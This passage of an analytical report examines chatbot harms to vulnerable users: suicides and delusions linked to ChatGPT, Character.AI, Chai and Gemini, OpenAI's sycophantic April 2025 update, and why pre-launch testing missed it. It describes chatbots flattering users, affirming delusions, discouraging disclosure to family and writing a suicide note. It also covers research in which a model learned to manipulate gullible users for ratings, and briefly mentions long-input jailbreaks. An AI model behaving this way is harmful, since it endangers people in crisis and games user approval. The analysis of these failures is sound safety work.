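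Fang and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, even after adjustment for how lonely or dependent they were at the start. But the researchers did not randomise how long people used it, so a bad month could have made someone lonelier and also led them to talk to ChatGPT more.

The experiment is also a poor guide to the cases in court. Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. At the global suicide rate, fewer than 0.01 suicides would be expected among 981 people in four weeks. Even if the trial had found no harm, we could infer almost nothing from it about someone who talks to a chatbot for four hours a day.

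A company could run a much more informative study, because it can already give different versions of a model to large groups of users and compare them. More than a million OpenAI users show signs of suicidal intent each week, so the company could check whether those who got a more sycophantic version were more likely to show such signs again a month later. Giving people a version known to be dangerous would be wrong, but OpenAI could study versions it was already comparing for other reasons.

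### When chatbots help

A fair estimate of harm also has to subtract the benefits. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, finds stronger evidence of short-term symptom relief from structured therapeutic chatbots than from companion chatbots. But a chatbot that guides people through set exercises is very different from a character that professes love, so the results for therapeutic chatbots don't show that Character.AI is safe. The review also says that researchers have documented harms such as dependence in some groups, but have not measured how much harm chatbots cause across the population.

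Most evidence on general-purpose chatbots is about how users feel. In McBain's November survey, 91.7% of the young people who had asked chatbots for mental health advice found it at least somewhat helpful. McBain and colleagues point out that this may partly reflect sycophancy. Users can rate advice highly, as they can give a thumbs-up, because it pleases them. Aarhus University reports that some of the Danish patients used chatbots in ways that may have been constructive, such as to understand their symptoms or ease loneliness. Østergaard remains sceptical of chatbot therapy and wants controlled trials as rigorous as those for any other treatment.

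A chatbot can also both help and harm the same person. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, students who felt supported by a chatbot tended to be less lonely later, but they also tended to become more anxious about dealing with people, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. Students with more support from real people did better on both counts, so the people who most need a chatbot's company may benefit least from it.

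The strongest argument that chatbots benefit vulnerable users is that the alternative is often no help at all. McBain and colleagues note that about 40% of American adolescents with major depression receive no mental health care. Even a mediocre reply could be better than none for someone with nobody to call at night. Any deaths chatbots prevent would be as hard to count as any they cause. But helping one user does not excuse an avoidable bad reply to another, and a developer can try to correct such replies while keeping the benefits.

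### What a transcript can show without statistics

A transcript can show that a chatbot behaved against its developer's stated intentions, whether or not this changed what the user did. One genuine conversation is enough to show this, without a base rate. Similarly, a hospital chart can show that a nurse gave a dying patient the wrong drug, even if nobody can tell whether the patient would otherwise have lived.

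OpenAI says one of its longstanding goals is for ChatGPT to "support and respect users' real-world relationships". When Adam Raine wrote that he wanted to leave a sign for his family to find, ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to. If that account is fair, the reply was wrong by OpenAI's own standard, even if Adam had ignored it or a jury accepted OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT did not cause his death. The company concedes in general terms that its model "may not behave as intended" in rare cases.

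OpenAI asks the public to reserve judgement because the cases involve "many factors and circumstances" that the first court filings often leave out. This is a good reason to be careful about saying what caused a death, but a weaker defence of a chatbot's particular reply. Even if a history of depression explains why someone was suicidal, it can't explain why a chatbot discouraged him from letting his family know.

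Transcripts sometimes give evidence about causes. Allan Brooks gave up his theory soon after Gemini doubted it, which suggests that the replies he received affected what he believed. In a suicide, though, the decisive step usually happens outside the conversation, so the transcript doesn't record it. Clinicians rarely find a single cause even when they can examine the patient. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* concludes that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the main one.

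An edited or selectively quoted transcript can mislead, even as evidence of misbehaviour. One bad reply also doesn't show how often the model gives such replies, or whether it misunderstood the user or had learned to put the user's approval first. A pattern across many conversations, or a good answer from the same model when someone asks the question neutrally, would be better evidence of a value error. Researchers could look for either without knowing whether anyone had died.

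## Why did testing miss the errors?

OpenAI tested every new version of ChatGPT in several ways before releasing it, but in April 2025 it still released one so sycophantic that ordinary users noticed within days. The company's account of the failure and later reporting show how a developer can run many tests and still miss an error in a model's values.

### The update of 25 April 2025

When OpenAI updates a model, its engineers try many small training changes separately, then combine the promising ones. The April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

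Giving user approval more weight can make training favour flattery even if the primary signal's scores stay the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that a cautious reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If the primary signal counts for 80% of the total, the cautious reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 5.8. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7 to 6. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

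For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions of ChatGPT down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. It then ran an A/B test, giving some users a new version while others kept the old one, and compared how the two groups behaved. The winner was a version called HH. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it the next day.

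The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off and was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off" but were more worried about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. If the employees are right, staff had identified the fault before the launch.

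OpenAI then launched an update that had good test scores, even though a few experts disliked it. A week later, it called this decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT's replies, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of them. One user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

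Releasing the model exposed the error quickly, but mainly because the flattery was absurd. When one user asked in jest whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Milder flattery remained after OpenAI restored an earlier version, called GG, from late March. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that these included GG, and that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG was probably the version Adam Raine was using when he died on 11 April, and probably also the one that told Allan Brooks in May that he had made a great discovery.

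### What the tests covered

OpenAI describes four kinds of check before a launch.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model behaved as intended in conversation | "Slightly off", according to some testers |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users; also questions about suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
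| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, preferences between replies, usage | Users liked it |

The safety tests that could block a launch were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". In a typical test of that kind, someone asks for help with a weapon and the model should refuse. But a man who asks whether his family is plotting against him has no bad intentions, and a refusal would not help him. OpenAI also tested how its models answered questions about suicide, but a model can answer those well and still tell a manic user that his theory will change the world.

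No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, prohibited it. OpenAI researchers were already studying how models mirror users and how users come to rely on models emotionally, but the company did not yet use their work in its launch process. It added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests only in October 2025.

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who later analysed Brooks's chats, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". This is close to the definition of a value error. OpenAI had written down the goal it wanted but had no test for whether the model shared it.

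### When users like the harmful reply

The A/B test was the only check that involved ordinary users, and it had the same flaw as the new reward signal. Thumbs-up ratings made flattery more likely in training, and the test then counted them as evidence that the update was good. If ChatGPT tells someone on the edge of mania that he is a genius, he may well approve of the reply and come back the next morning, and the test would count both reactions in the update's favor. A larger test would not have fixed this, because it would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

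It makes some sense to measure approval and return visits, since people tend to return to a useful product. An OpenAI spokesperson gave this reason in defending the company's interest in return visits. But the measures fail for users who are harmed by coming back. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, goes further in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*. He thinks any use of thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

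Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had demonstrated one of those ways in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small open model that already had safety training, let it talk to simulated users who rated its replies, trained it on the ratings, and repeated the process. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and rewarded it for encouraging them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

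The researchers then made only 2% of the users gullible and dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer who looked at average behaviour would have seen almost nothing wrong. Standard tests for sycophancy also often missed the change. When the researchers mixed safety examples into the training, the model did better on safety tests but kept most of its harmful behaviour.

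The experiment probably makes vulnerable people easier to recognise than they are in real life, because the researchers wrote clues about gullibility into the users' backgrounds. OpenAI also combined user feedback with many other signals, so the experiment can't show that ChatGPT singled out vulnerable users. It does show that a sycophancy test might not have been enough. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler criticises OpenAI for not having run "the right tests", but also asks what those tests would have found.

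### Why a trial can't show rare deaths

Suppose an update causes one extra death a week for every 100 million users. The rate is invented, but it is low enough to be hard to notice and high enough to matter. In a one-week trial with 100,000 users, the expected number of extra deaths is 0.001, and the chance of seeing none is

$$e^{-0.001} \approx 99.9\%.$$

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025. Releasing the update to all of them would cause about five deaths a week, or 260 a year. The trial would need 300 million users for a week, or 100,000 users for 57 years, to have a 95% chance of including even one extra death.

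Five extra suicides a week would be hard to detect among 500 million chatbot users. At the global suicide rate, about 850 of those users would die by suicide each week anyway, and that number varies by about 30 from week to week through chance alone.

A developer therefore has to look for something more common than death, such as bad replies to people in crisis, and first it has to find those people. Take the 0.07% of weekly users who, by OpenAI's estimate, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The share of flagged users who are really in crisis is

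$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.0007}{0.95 \times 0.0007 + 0.01 \times 0.9993} \approx 6\%.$$

About 15 of every 16 flags are false alarms. With 500 million users, the detector would flag more than five million people a week, far too many for staff to review their conversations. If software instead acted on every flag, for example by locking the account or alerting a relative, most of the people affected would not be in crisis.

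The same detector would be much more useful in a trial, because it could help find replies that might lead to a death even if the trial were far too small to detect any deaths. Among 100,000 users it would flag about 1,070, including 67 of the 70 in crisis, and a small team could read that many conversations. Suppose the old version gives a bad reply to 10% of the people in crisis and the new one to 30%. With 100,000 users on each version, the readers would find about 7 bad replies from the old version and 20 from the new. Chance alone would produce such a gap in fewer than one in a hundred trials.

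Such a trial would reduce participants' privacy somewhat, though the company could ask for their consent. OpenAI did nothing like this for the April update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

### Safeguards that weaken over time

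A one-week trial would also miss harm that takes a month to develop, and most tests are far shorter than a week. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day Raine's parents sued, OpenAI wrote that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then give an answer that goes against its safeguards many messages later. This weakening over a long conversation is called *safeguard decay*.

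*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) measured how earlier conversation affects chatbots' replies to a delusional user. One of the researchers played Lee, a depressed and isolated man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with a version of GPT-5. The team then gave five models the same 12 worrying messages from Lee, including one in which he proposed to stop taking his psychiatric medication. Each model received each message three times: with no earlier conversation, after the first 50 turns, and after all 116. People who did not know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as questioning it.

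| GPT-4o's average score | No earlier conversation | After 50 turns | After 116 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.77 | 1.50 | 2.12 |
| Safety | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

When Lee asked about consciousness in a new chat, GPT-4o said it had none, but after 116 turns it called itself "an emergent mind". The scores are rough because the team collected only one reply to each message and the model was continuing a conversation that another model had written. But the trend for GPT-4o was far too strong to be chance.

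The researchers used the original GPT-4o from May 2024, so the April update cannot have caused the decay. The weakness existed almost a year before that update, and a test with a long enough conversation could have found it. Nicholls and colleagues note that earlier multi-turn tests usually stopped after 8 to 20 turns. Raine's conversations eventually exceeded 650 messages a day.

Developers had some reason to expect the problem. In 2024, researchers described two ways to break a model's safety training through a long input. An attacker can start with harmless requests and escalate gradually, or fill the conversation with examples of the forbidden behaviour until the model copies them. A user who is becoming delusional may do much the same by accident. A company that tests long conversations only for deliberate attacks can know about the weakness without connecting it to users in distress.

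Longer conversations do not make every model less safe. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 gave safer replies as Lee's conversation grew longer, apparently because the additional turns gave them more evidence that he was unwell. The same turns made GPT-4o's replies less safe.

### Could cheaper tests have found the error?

Sycophancy was a familiar problem by 2025. A researcher had warned in 2021 of models that "single-mindedly pursue human approval", and Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022. The following year, Anthropic researchers collected 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanic activity forms mountains. They found that preference models, the automated graders that stand in for human ratings during training, often gave a higher score to a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception than to a correct one. Georgetown Law lists two sets of sycophancy questions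 that anyone could download. OpenAI could have run them cheaply before the April launch, and they might have caught the cruder flattery, but they would have been less likely to reveal how the model treated someone who was losing touch with reality.

A test for such errors can be small. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) used ten messages, two for each of five symptoms, including suicidal thoughts and delusions. In one, a client says he knows he is dead and wonders why people are treating him normally. A good reply would tell him that he is probably alive, but none of the general-purpose models tested did. Even with instructions designed to bring out its best behaviour, a GPT-4o version from November 2024 responded appropriately to only about 45% of the messages about delusions and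 around 80% of those about suicidal thoughts. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time across all the symptoms.

The study appeared in April 2025, the month of the update, and tested a version that was already five months old. Moore and colleagues also inserted their messages into transcripts of real therapy sessions, and the models did slightly better with the transcripts than without them. Like the results for the safer models in Lee's conversation, this indicates that length alone does not weaken safeguards.

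Other outside tests followed that summer. For a study in *Psychiatric Services*, Ryan McBain and others asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, which experts had ranked by risk. They asked each question 100 times and collected 9,000 replies. According to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, all three chatbots declined the most dangerous questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the least risky ones. But ChatGPT directly answered questions in the second-highest risk category 78% of the time, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide new study finds*. A company that checked only the most obvious cases would have concluded that its safeguards worked. Ortutay (2025) reported the results the day the Raines filed their lawsuit.

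Companion chatbots were just as easy to test. One researcher, working alone, designed and published *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025), which tested whether ten therapy and companion bots would endorse harmful or unwise plans proposed by three fictional teenagers in distress.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (September 2025) tested eight models with simulated users in 16 scenarios. In half of the scenarios, the users stated the delusion and the harmful plan openly. In the other half, they disguised both as ordinary requests, and the models did significantly worse. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested any kind of help. On a scale from 0 (challenging the delusion) to 2 (amplifying it), Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.26, GPT-5 0.42, GPT-4o 1.08 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.34, so developers were getting very different results with the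 technology of the same period. Large differences remained in *Lost in Delusion* (2026), where GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 went along with delusions in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% to 61% for four open models.

Results also depend on which simulated user the tester chooses. In Spiral-Bench, which the AI researcher Sam Paech released in August 2025, a model plays a trusting "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. The Decoder reports scores from 22.4 for a DeepSeek model to more than 86 for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 did poorly on Spiral-Bench but well with the differently written patients in *AI induced psychosis*. A developer that relies on one simulated user may fix the model's behaviour only with that user.

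Anthropic and OpenAI also found the problem when they tested each other's models for it in 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* reports that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 tended to agree with users who seemed delusional, especially in longer conversations.

Such tests are easier to design in hindsight. The scenarios in *The Psychogenic Machine* came from press reports about people who had already been harmed, so the test's low cost doesn't prove that anyone would have thought of it in 2024. But Moore and colleagues took their standards from clinical guidelines, which tell therapists not to collude with delusions or encourage suicidal thoughts. Developers could have learned that before anyone died. By April 2025, when the work by Williams and colleagues was also available, OpenAI had enough information to know what to test for, though not how often it would find a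 problem.

Automated grading, which companies and researchers both rely on to check thousands of replies, can also miss errors. In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, from March 2025, chatbots and experts rated the same replies to suicidal people. GPT-4o ranked the replies in nearly the same order as the experts, but it scored 40 of the 48 higher than the experts did. A grader like this can pass a chatbot that experts would reject, even if it can tell which of two versions is better.

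Outsiders also can't be sure they are testing what people use. They usually reach a model through an API, a connection for programmers, rather than the chat app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app. GPT-5's behaviour through the API reversed completely between August and October 2025, with no public explanation.

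A test can also make a chatbot look safer than it is. *DelusionEval* replayed real harmful conversations, and GPT-4o behaved much better than ChatGPT had in the originals, most of which had also come from GPT-4o. Some of this difference is expected, because the study selected conversations that had gone badly. But the replay also left out ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats and any hidden instructions, which may have made the original replies worse. Only the developer can run the test with these included.

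## What warnings came before the lawsuits, and who acted on them?

OpenAI's staff worried about vulnerable users before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the company let outside developers build on its language model. One app that used it was Replika, whose users create AI friends. Many users fell in love with their companions, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, some wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

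Staff argued about this in memos and on Slack. Krueger thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for "adult content". People had noticed a problem, tested for it and changed a policy, much as we would expect from low-stakes discovery. But the new rule covered sexual content rather than the dependence described in the forum posts, so it did nothing for someone who became attached to a chatbot that helped with homework.

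Krueger told The New York Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She said this after several deaths, and hindsight can make a warning seem clearer than it was, but her tests and the debate about Replika date from 2020. Staff foresaw that people would come to depend on chatbots and would sometimes get dangerous answers, but the debate doesn't seem to have covered delusions.

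Google had a similar warning about the technology behind Character.AI. Its executives decided that Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas' chatbot prototype was not yet safe to release, and the two men left the company in 2021, according to CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide*. A former Google employee told CBS that both men knew the early technology was potentially dangerous. In 2023 Shazeer said the technology was ready "not in five years when we solve all the problems, but like now". Character.AI says it has "always prioritized safety for all users".

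Google acted on the warning, but its caution could not protect users from less cautious developers, including its own former staff. The two engineers started their own company, Character.AI, and released a chatbot there. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and hired both founders back.

### The death of a Chai user in 2023

In March 2023, La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) reported a Belgian widow's account of her husband's death. He was in his thirties, had two young children and had become extremely anxious about climate change. For six weeks he confided in Eliza, a character on the companion app Chai. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* reported that he offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would save humanity through AI, and that Eliza did not try to dissuade him when he shared suicidal thoughts. Vice's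 *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) reported that Eliza also told him his wife and children were dead.

His widow had been worried about his mental state before the intense conversations with Eliza began. She and the psychiatrist who had treated him believe he would not have taken his life without those conversations. Their opinion is informed, but it can't establish what caused his death. The transcript is better evidence of how Eliza behaved, though outsiders know it only from what his widow showed journalists.

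Chai reacted quickly. William Beauchamp, a co-founder, said his team had "worked around the clock" to show a helpful message beneath any conversation about something unsafe. The other co-founder, Thomas Rianlan, said it would be wrong to blame the open-source model behind Chai's own, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's work. His unusually frank statement shows that Chai's founders knew which part of the training had made Eliza so compelling.

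Chai added a helpline message below the chatbot's replies but did not change that training. When Vice's reporters tried the app after this correction, the model still gave very harmful answers about suicide to anyone who asked directly.

Other companies could have learned from the Chai case. Character.AI had been open to the public for six months when the story appeared, and it announced its own helpline pop-up 19 months later. Juliana Peralta and Sewell Setzer both died during those 19 months. Chai had shown that a company could add a pop-up quickly, though one might not have saved either of them.

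Researchers and regulators had also warned publicly by then. Italy had banned Replika, citing "real risks to children". Replika had limited erotic role-play, and some users who had come to depend on it had mental health crises. Vice quotes the linguist Emily Bender on a charity that had used a chatbot to counsel people. She said language models don't understand the situation they are in, and that using them in sensitive situations meant taking "unknown risks". Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the original ELIZA program in 1966, had been disturbed by how readily people confided in it when it only reflected their own words.

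These warnings correctly predicted that people would become attached to chatbots, but they were too general for an engineer to know what to test. The Belgian transcript was much more specific. It showed a chatbot going along with almost all of an anxious man's reasoning, as ChatGPT did with Allan Brooks two years later.

### OpenAI's study and the emails of March 2025

OpenAI began studying users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT after developing a more humanlike voice for it in 2024. Outside testers who tried the voice thanked the chatbot more often, and some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. That autumn, OpenAI safety researchers worked with a team at MIT on a survey of more than 4,000 users and on the four-week trial with 981 people described earlier.

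The voice made no difference, though the team had expected it to. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most fared worst. Their conversations were more emotional and sometimes included pet names or discussions of whether AI is conscious. The researchers published these findings in March 2025.

The researchers also proposed nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The company set the idea aside for months.

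The study could not show that heavy use had caused the harm, as critics said, but a company doesn't need that proof to justify a break reminder. A reminder takes little work to add, users can dismiss it, and engineers can remove it if it doesn't help. OpenAI could have gathered better evidence by showing the reminder to half of its heaviest users and comparing the two groups.

That same month, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The senders felt that it understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to a few senior colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, says this put the behaviour "on our radar".

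The company's leaders could easily have mistaken these emails for fan mail, since the senders seem to have been delighted. A few dozen emails are also weak evidence of how common a problem is. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users was having conversations like these, and that one in 1,000 of them wrote to the leaders. The leaders would receive 50 emails about a problem affecting 50,000 people. But they could receive the same number if the 50 senders were unusual and nobody else was affected.

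Someone had to search the conversations to tell the difference, and OpenAI was not yet searching them for signs of distress. A month later it released the sycophantic April update, after a trial in which it counted users' return visits in the update's favour.

The company came to understand the problem through its study, the reaction to the April update and further reports from users. In June Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told staff what his team was doing to protect vulnerable users. Colleagues approached him afterwards, and some told him about relatives or friends who had been through difficult experiences. Altman later wrote that there could be serious problems "for a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told the Times that this may understate the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional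 thinking.

OpenAI acknowledged on 4 August 2025, in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*, that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", though it called such cases rare. It introduced break reminders the same day, about five months after the researchers published their findings. It also said it had worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries on ways to evaluate long, complex conversations.

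This was three weeks before Adam Raine's parents sued, so OpenAI had learned about delusions from users and its own researchers, not from a lawsuit. But Raine had already been dead for almost four months, and OpenAI did not say publicly that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations until the day his parents sued.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries's investigation is the best public evidence of what OpenAI knew, but it has the usual weaknesses of interviews after the event. Some employees spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, so each group had reasons to favour a certain version. The reporters also found nearly 50 people who had gone through mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Outsiders could therefore find dozens of cases by looking for them, though these numbers don't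 show how often such crises happen or what caused them.

### How long recognition took

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in early February 2025. She had told neither her parents nor her therapist how bad things were. About five months later, her best friend asked to see Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, according to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Rottenberg had used a prompt from Reddit to make the chatbot act as a therapist called Harry.

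Many of Harry's replies would have passed a simple safety check. When Rottenberg mentioned suicidal thoughts, Harry told her to seek professional help and gave her a crisis line number. But the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log, says it failed to explore why Rottenberg wouldn't confide in her therapist. Harry also refused twice to write a suicide note for her, then wrote one the third time she asked. Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot, the people around her daughter would have seen more of her distress. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since strengthened ChatGPT's responses.

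Reiley and her husband chose not to sue. She wrote about her daughter in The New York Times in August 2025, and without that essay the case might never have become public.

The table compares her case with five others. The last column lists the company's first change relevant to each case, whether or not the case prompted it.

| User and chatbot | Death | How the chats came to light | First suit or press report | Recognition lag | First related change |
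|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian man, Chai | Early 2023 | His widow found them | Press, March 2023 | A few weeks | Helpline message, March 2023 |
| Juliana Peralta, Character.AI | 8 November 2023 | A technician recovered them from her phone in 2025 | Suit, announced 16 September 2025 | 22 months | Higher age rating, about July 2024 |
| Sewell Setzer III, Character.AI | 28 February 2024 | His mother quoted them in her suit | Suit, 22 October 2024 | Nearly 8 months | Higher age rating, about July 2024 |
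| Sophie Rottenberg, ChatGPT | Early February 2025 | A friend looked on her laptop | Mother's essay, August 2025 | About 6 months | Optional alert to a trusted contact, May 2026 |
| Adam Raine, ChatGPT | 11 April 2025 | His parents searched his devices | Suit, 26 August 2025 | 4½ months | Parental controls, September 2025 |
| Jonathan Gavalas, Gemini | 2 October 2025 | His family printed thousands of pages for lawyers | Suit, 4 March 2026 | 5 months | Promise to improve safeguards, March 2026 |

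The detail about the printed pages comes from Hoodline (2026), and Google's promise comes from AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*. Google also pointed to a $30 million donation to mental health hotlines, which it said was unrelated to the case.

Several of these lags were longer than the time between model releases. OpenAI released updates in late March and April 2025, and Altman later described both as too sycophantic. Rottenberg had already died by then, but nobody had opened her conversations. Setzer died during the 22 months before anyone publicly connected Peralta's death to Character.AI.

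The lags seem to shorten over time, from 22 months for Peralta to about five for Raine and Gavalas. Some of the decrease may be real, since families and lawyers now know to look for a chatbot. But recent deaths with long lags aren't public yet. If someone died in October 2025 and the case took as long to surface as Peralta's, the public would not hear of it until August 2027. The table also omits cases that nobody ever connects to a chatbot, so it probably makes recognition look faster than it is.

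### Why it took so long

The conversations were private and looked ordinary from outside. CBS counted 55 times that Peralta told the character Hero she was feeling suicidal. Her mother saw her typing and assumed she was texting friends. "I didn't know I needed to look for it," her mother said of the app. Many of these users had begun with harmless requests. Gavalas used Gemini for help with writing and shopping, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google responds to lawsuit alleging Gemini coached a man to kill himself* (2026). Rottenberg asked ChatGPT for recipes, help with job applications and names for a puppy.

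Families often found the chatbot conversations by luck. In *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter's ChatGPT Log*, Reiley told Hepburn that her daughter's best friend thought to look for a log. The Washington Post (2025) describes a mother who searched her daughter's phone after the girl left it behind during volleyball practice. She found TikTok and Snapchat, deleted them and thought she had solved the problem. She heard of Character.AI only because her frightened daughter asked whether she had looked at it, then dismissed it as "just chats". Doe (2025), a mother who testified to the Senate, had set screen time limits and parental controls and allowed her son no social media, but she says she found the chats on his phone after months of abuse by the characters.

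Nobody had to report such cases to an authority that could compare them. The police report on Peralta's death mentioned Character.AI, but it went only to her family. US drug companies must report serious suspected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration, which can notice patterns that a single doctor would miss. CBS reported that, as of December 2025, there were no federal laws on the use or development of chatbots.

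A law firm did some of this work when one of its lawyers connected Peralta's death with Setzer's. Law firms are a poor substitute for a public register because they see only the families who come to them, and they earn money from the cases they take.

A duty to report would be difficult to apply because a company usually doesn't learn that a user has died, and many users will die by suicide whatever a chatbot tells them. A useful rule would probably have to cover both deaths that relatives or police report to the company and dangerous replies to people in crisis, which the company can find in its own records.

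Each death also had its own plausible explanation. The Belgian man was afraid of climate change. Rottenberg was looking for work, which her parents thought explained her anxiety. Peralta had grown moody, and her mother "just chalked it up to growing up", she says in CBS News' *Colorado family sues AI chatbot company after daughter's suicide*. These explanations were reasonable and may be partly true. After the Belgian death, an interviewer for La Libre referred to an "apparently exceptional case". That was fair with only one case to go on, and it gave people little reason to look for others.

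### Undetected, misread or unheeded

There is no public evidence that anyone at Character.AI or OpenAI read Peralta's, Setzer's, Rottenberg's or Raine's conversations while they were alive, although software had flagged many of Raine's messages. Gavalas's father alleges that Gemini recorded his son's conversations about violence and suicide without triggering any human review, according to Law Commentary's *Google Sued Over Gemini AI Chatbot’s Alleged Role in Man’s Suicide*. Google says Gemini referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times.

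OpenAI received signs of delusion but misread them. Its leaders had the March emails, which staff treated as a curiosity. When some testers disliked the April update's tone, staff saw it as a matter of style. In May, Brooks sent the company excerpts from his own chats, and staff handled them as a routine support request. Each reading was understandable, but someone who knew what mania looks like might have recognized the problem before the summer by looking at all three together.

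Companies understood emotional dependence much earlier and did the least about it. OpenAI's staff debated it in 2020, and its researchers had measured it by March 2025. Companies probably did so little because dependence looks like commercial success. In early 2023 OpenAI hired a firm to track how often people used ChatGPT, which was controversial inside the company. By April 2025 the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of progress, and people who can't stop talking to a chatbot raise that rate as much as people who find it useful.

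Character.AI's missing helpline message also belongs here, because the company had Chai's example to follow.

More ignored warnings may come to light if courts obtain the companies' records. According to Fortune (2025), the seven suits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". OpenAI denies that anyone explicitly raised sycophancy during hands-on testing of the April 2025 update, but that update came nearly a year after GPT-4o's original release. Internal messages from 2024 could show whether anyone gave such a warning and who received it.

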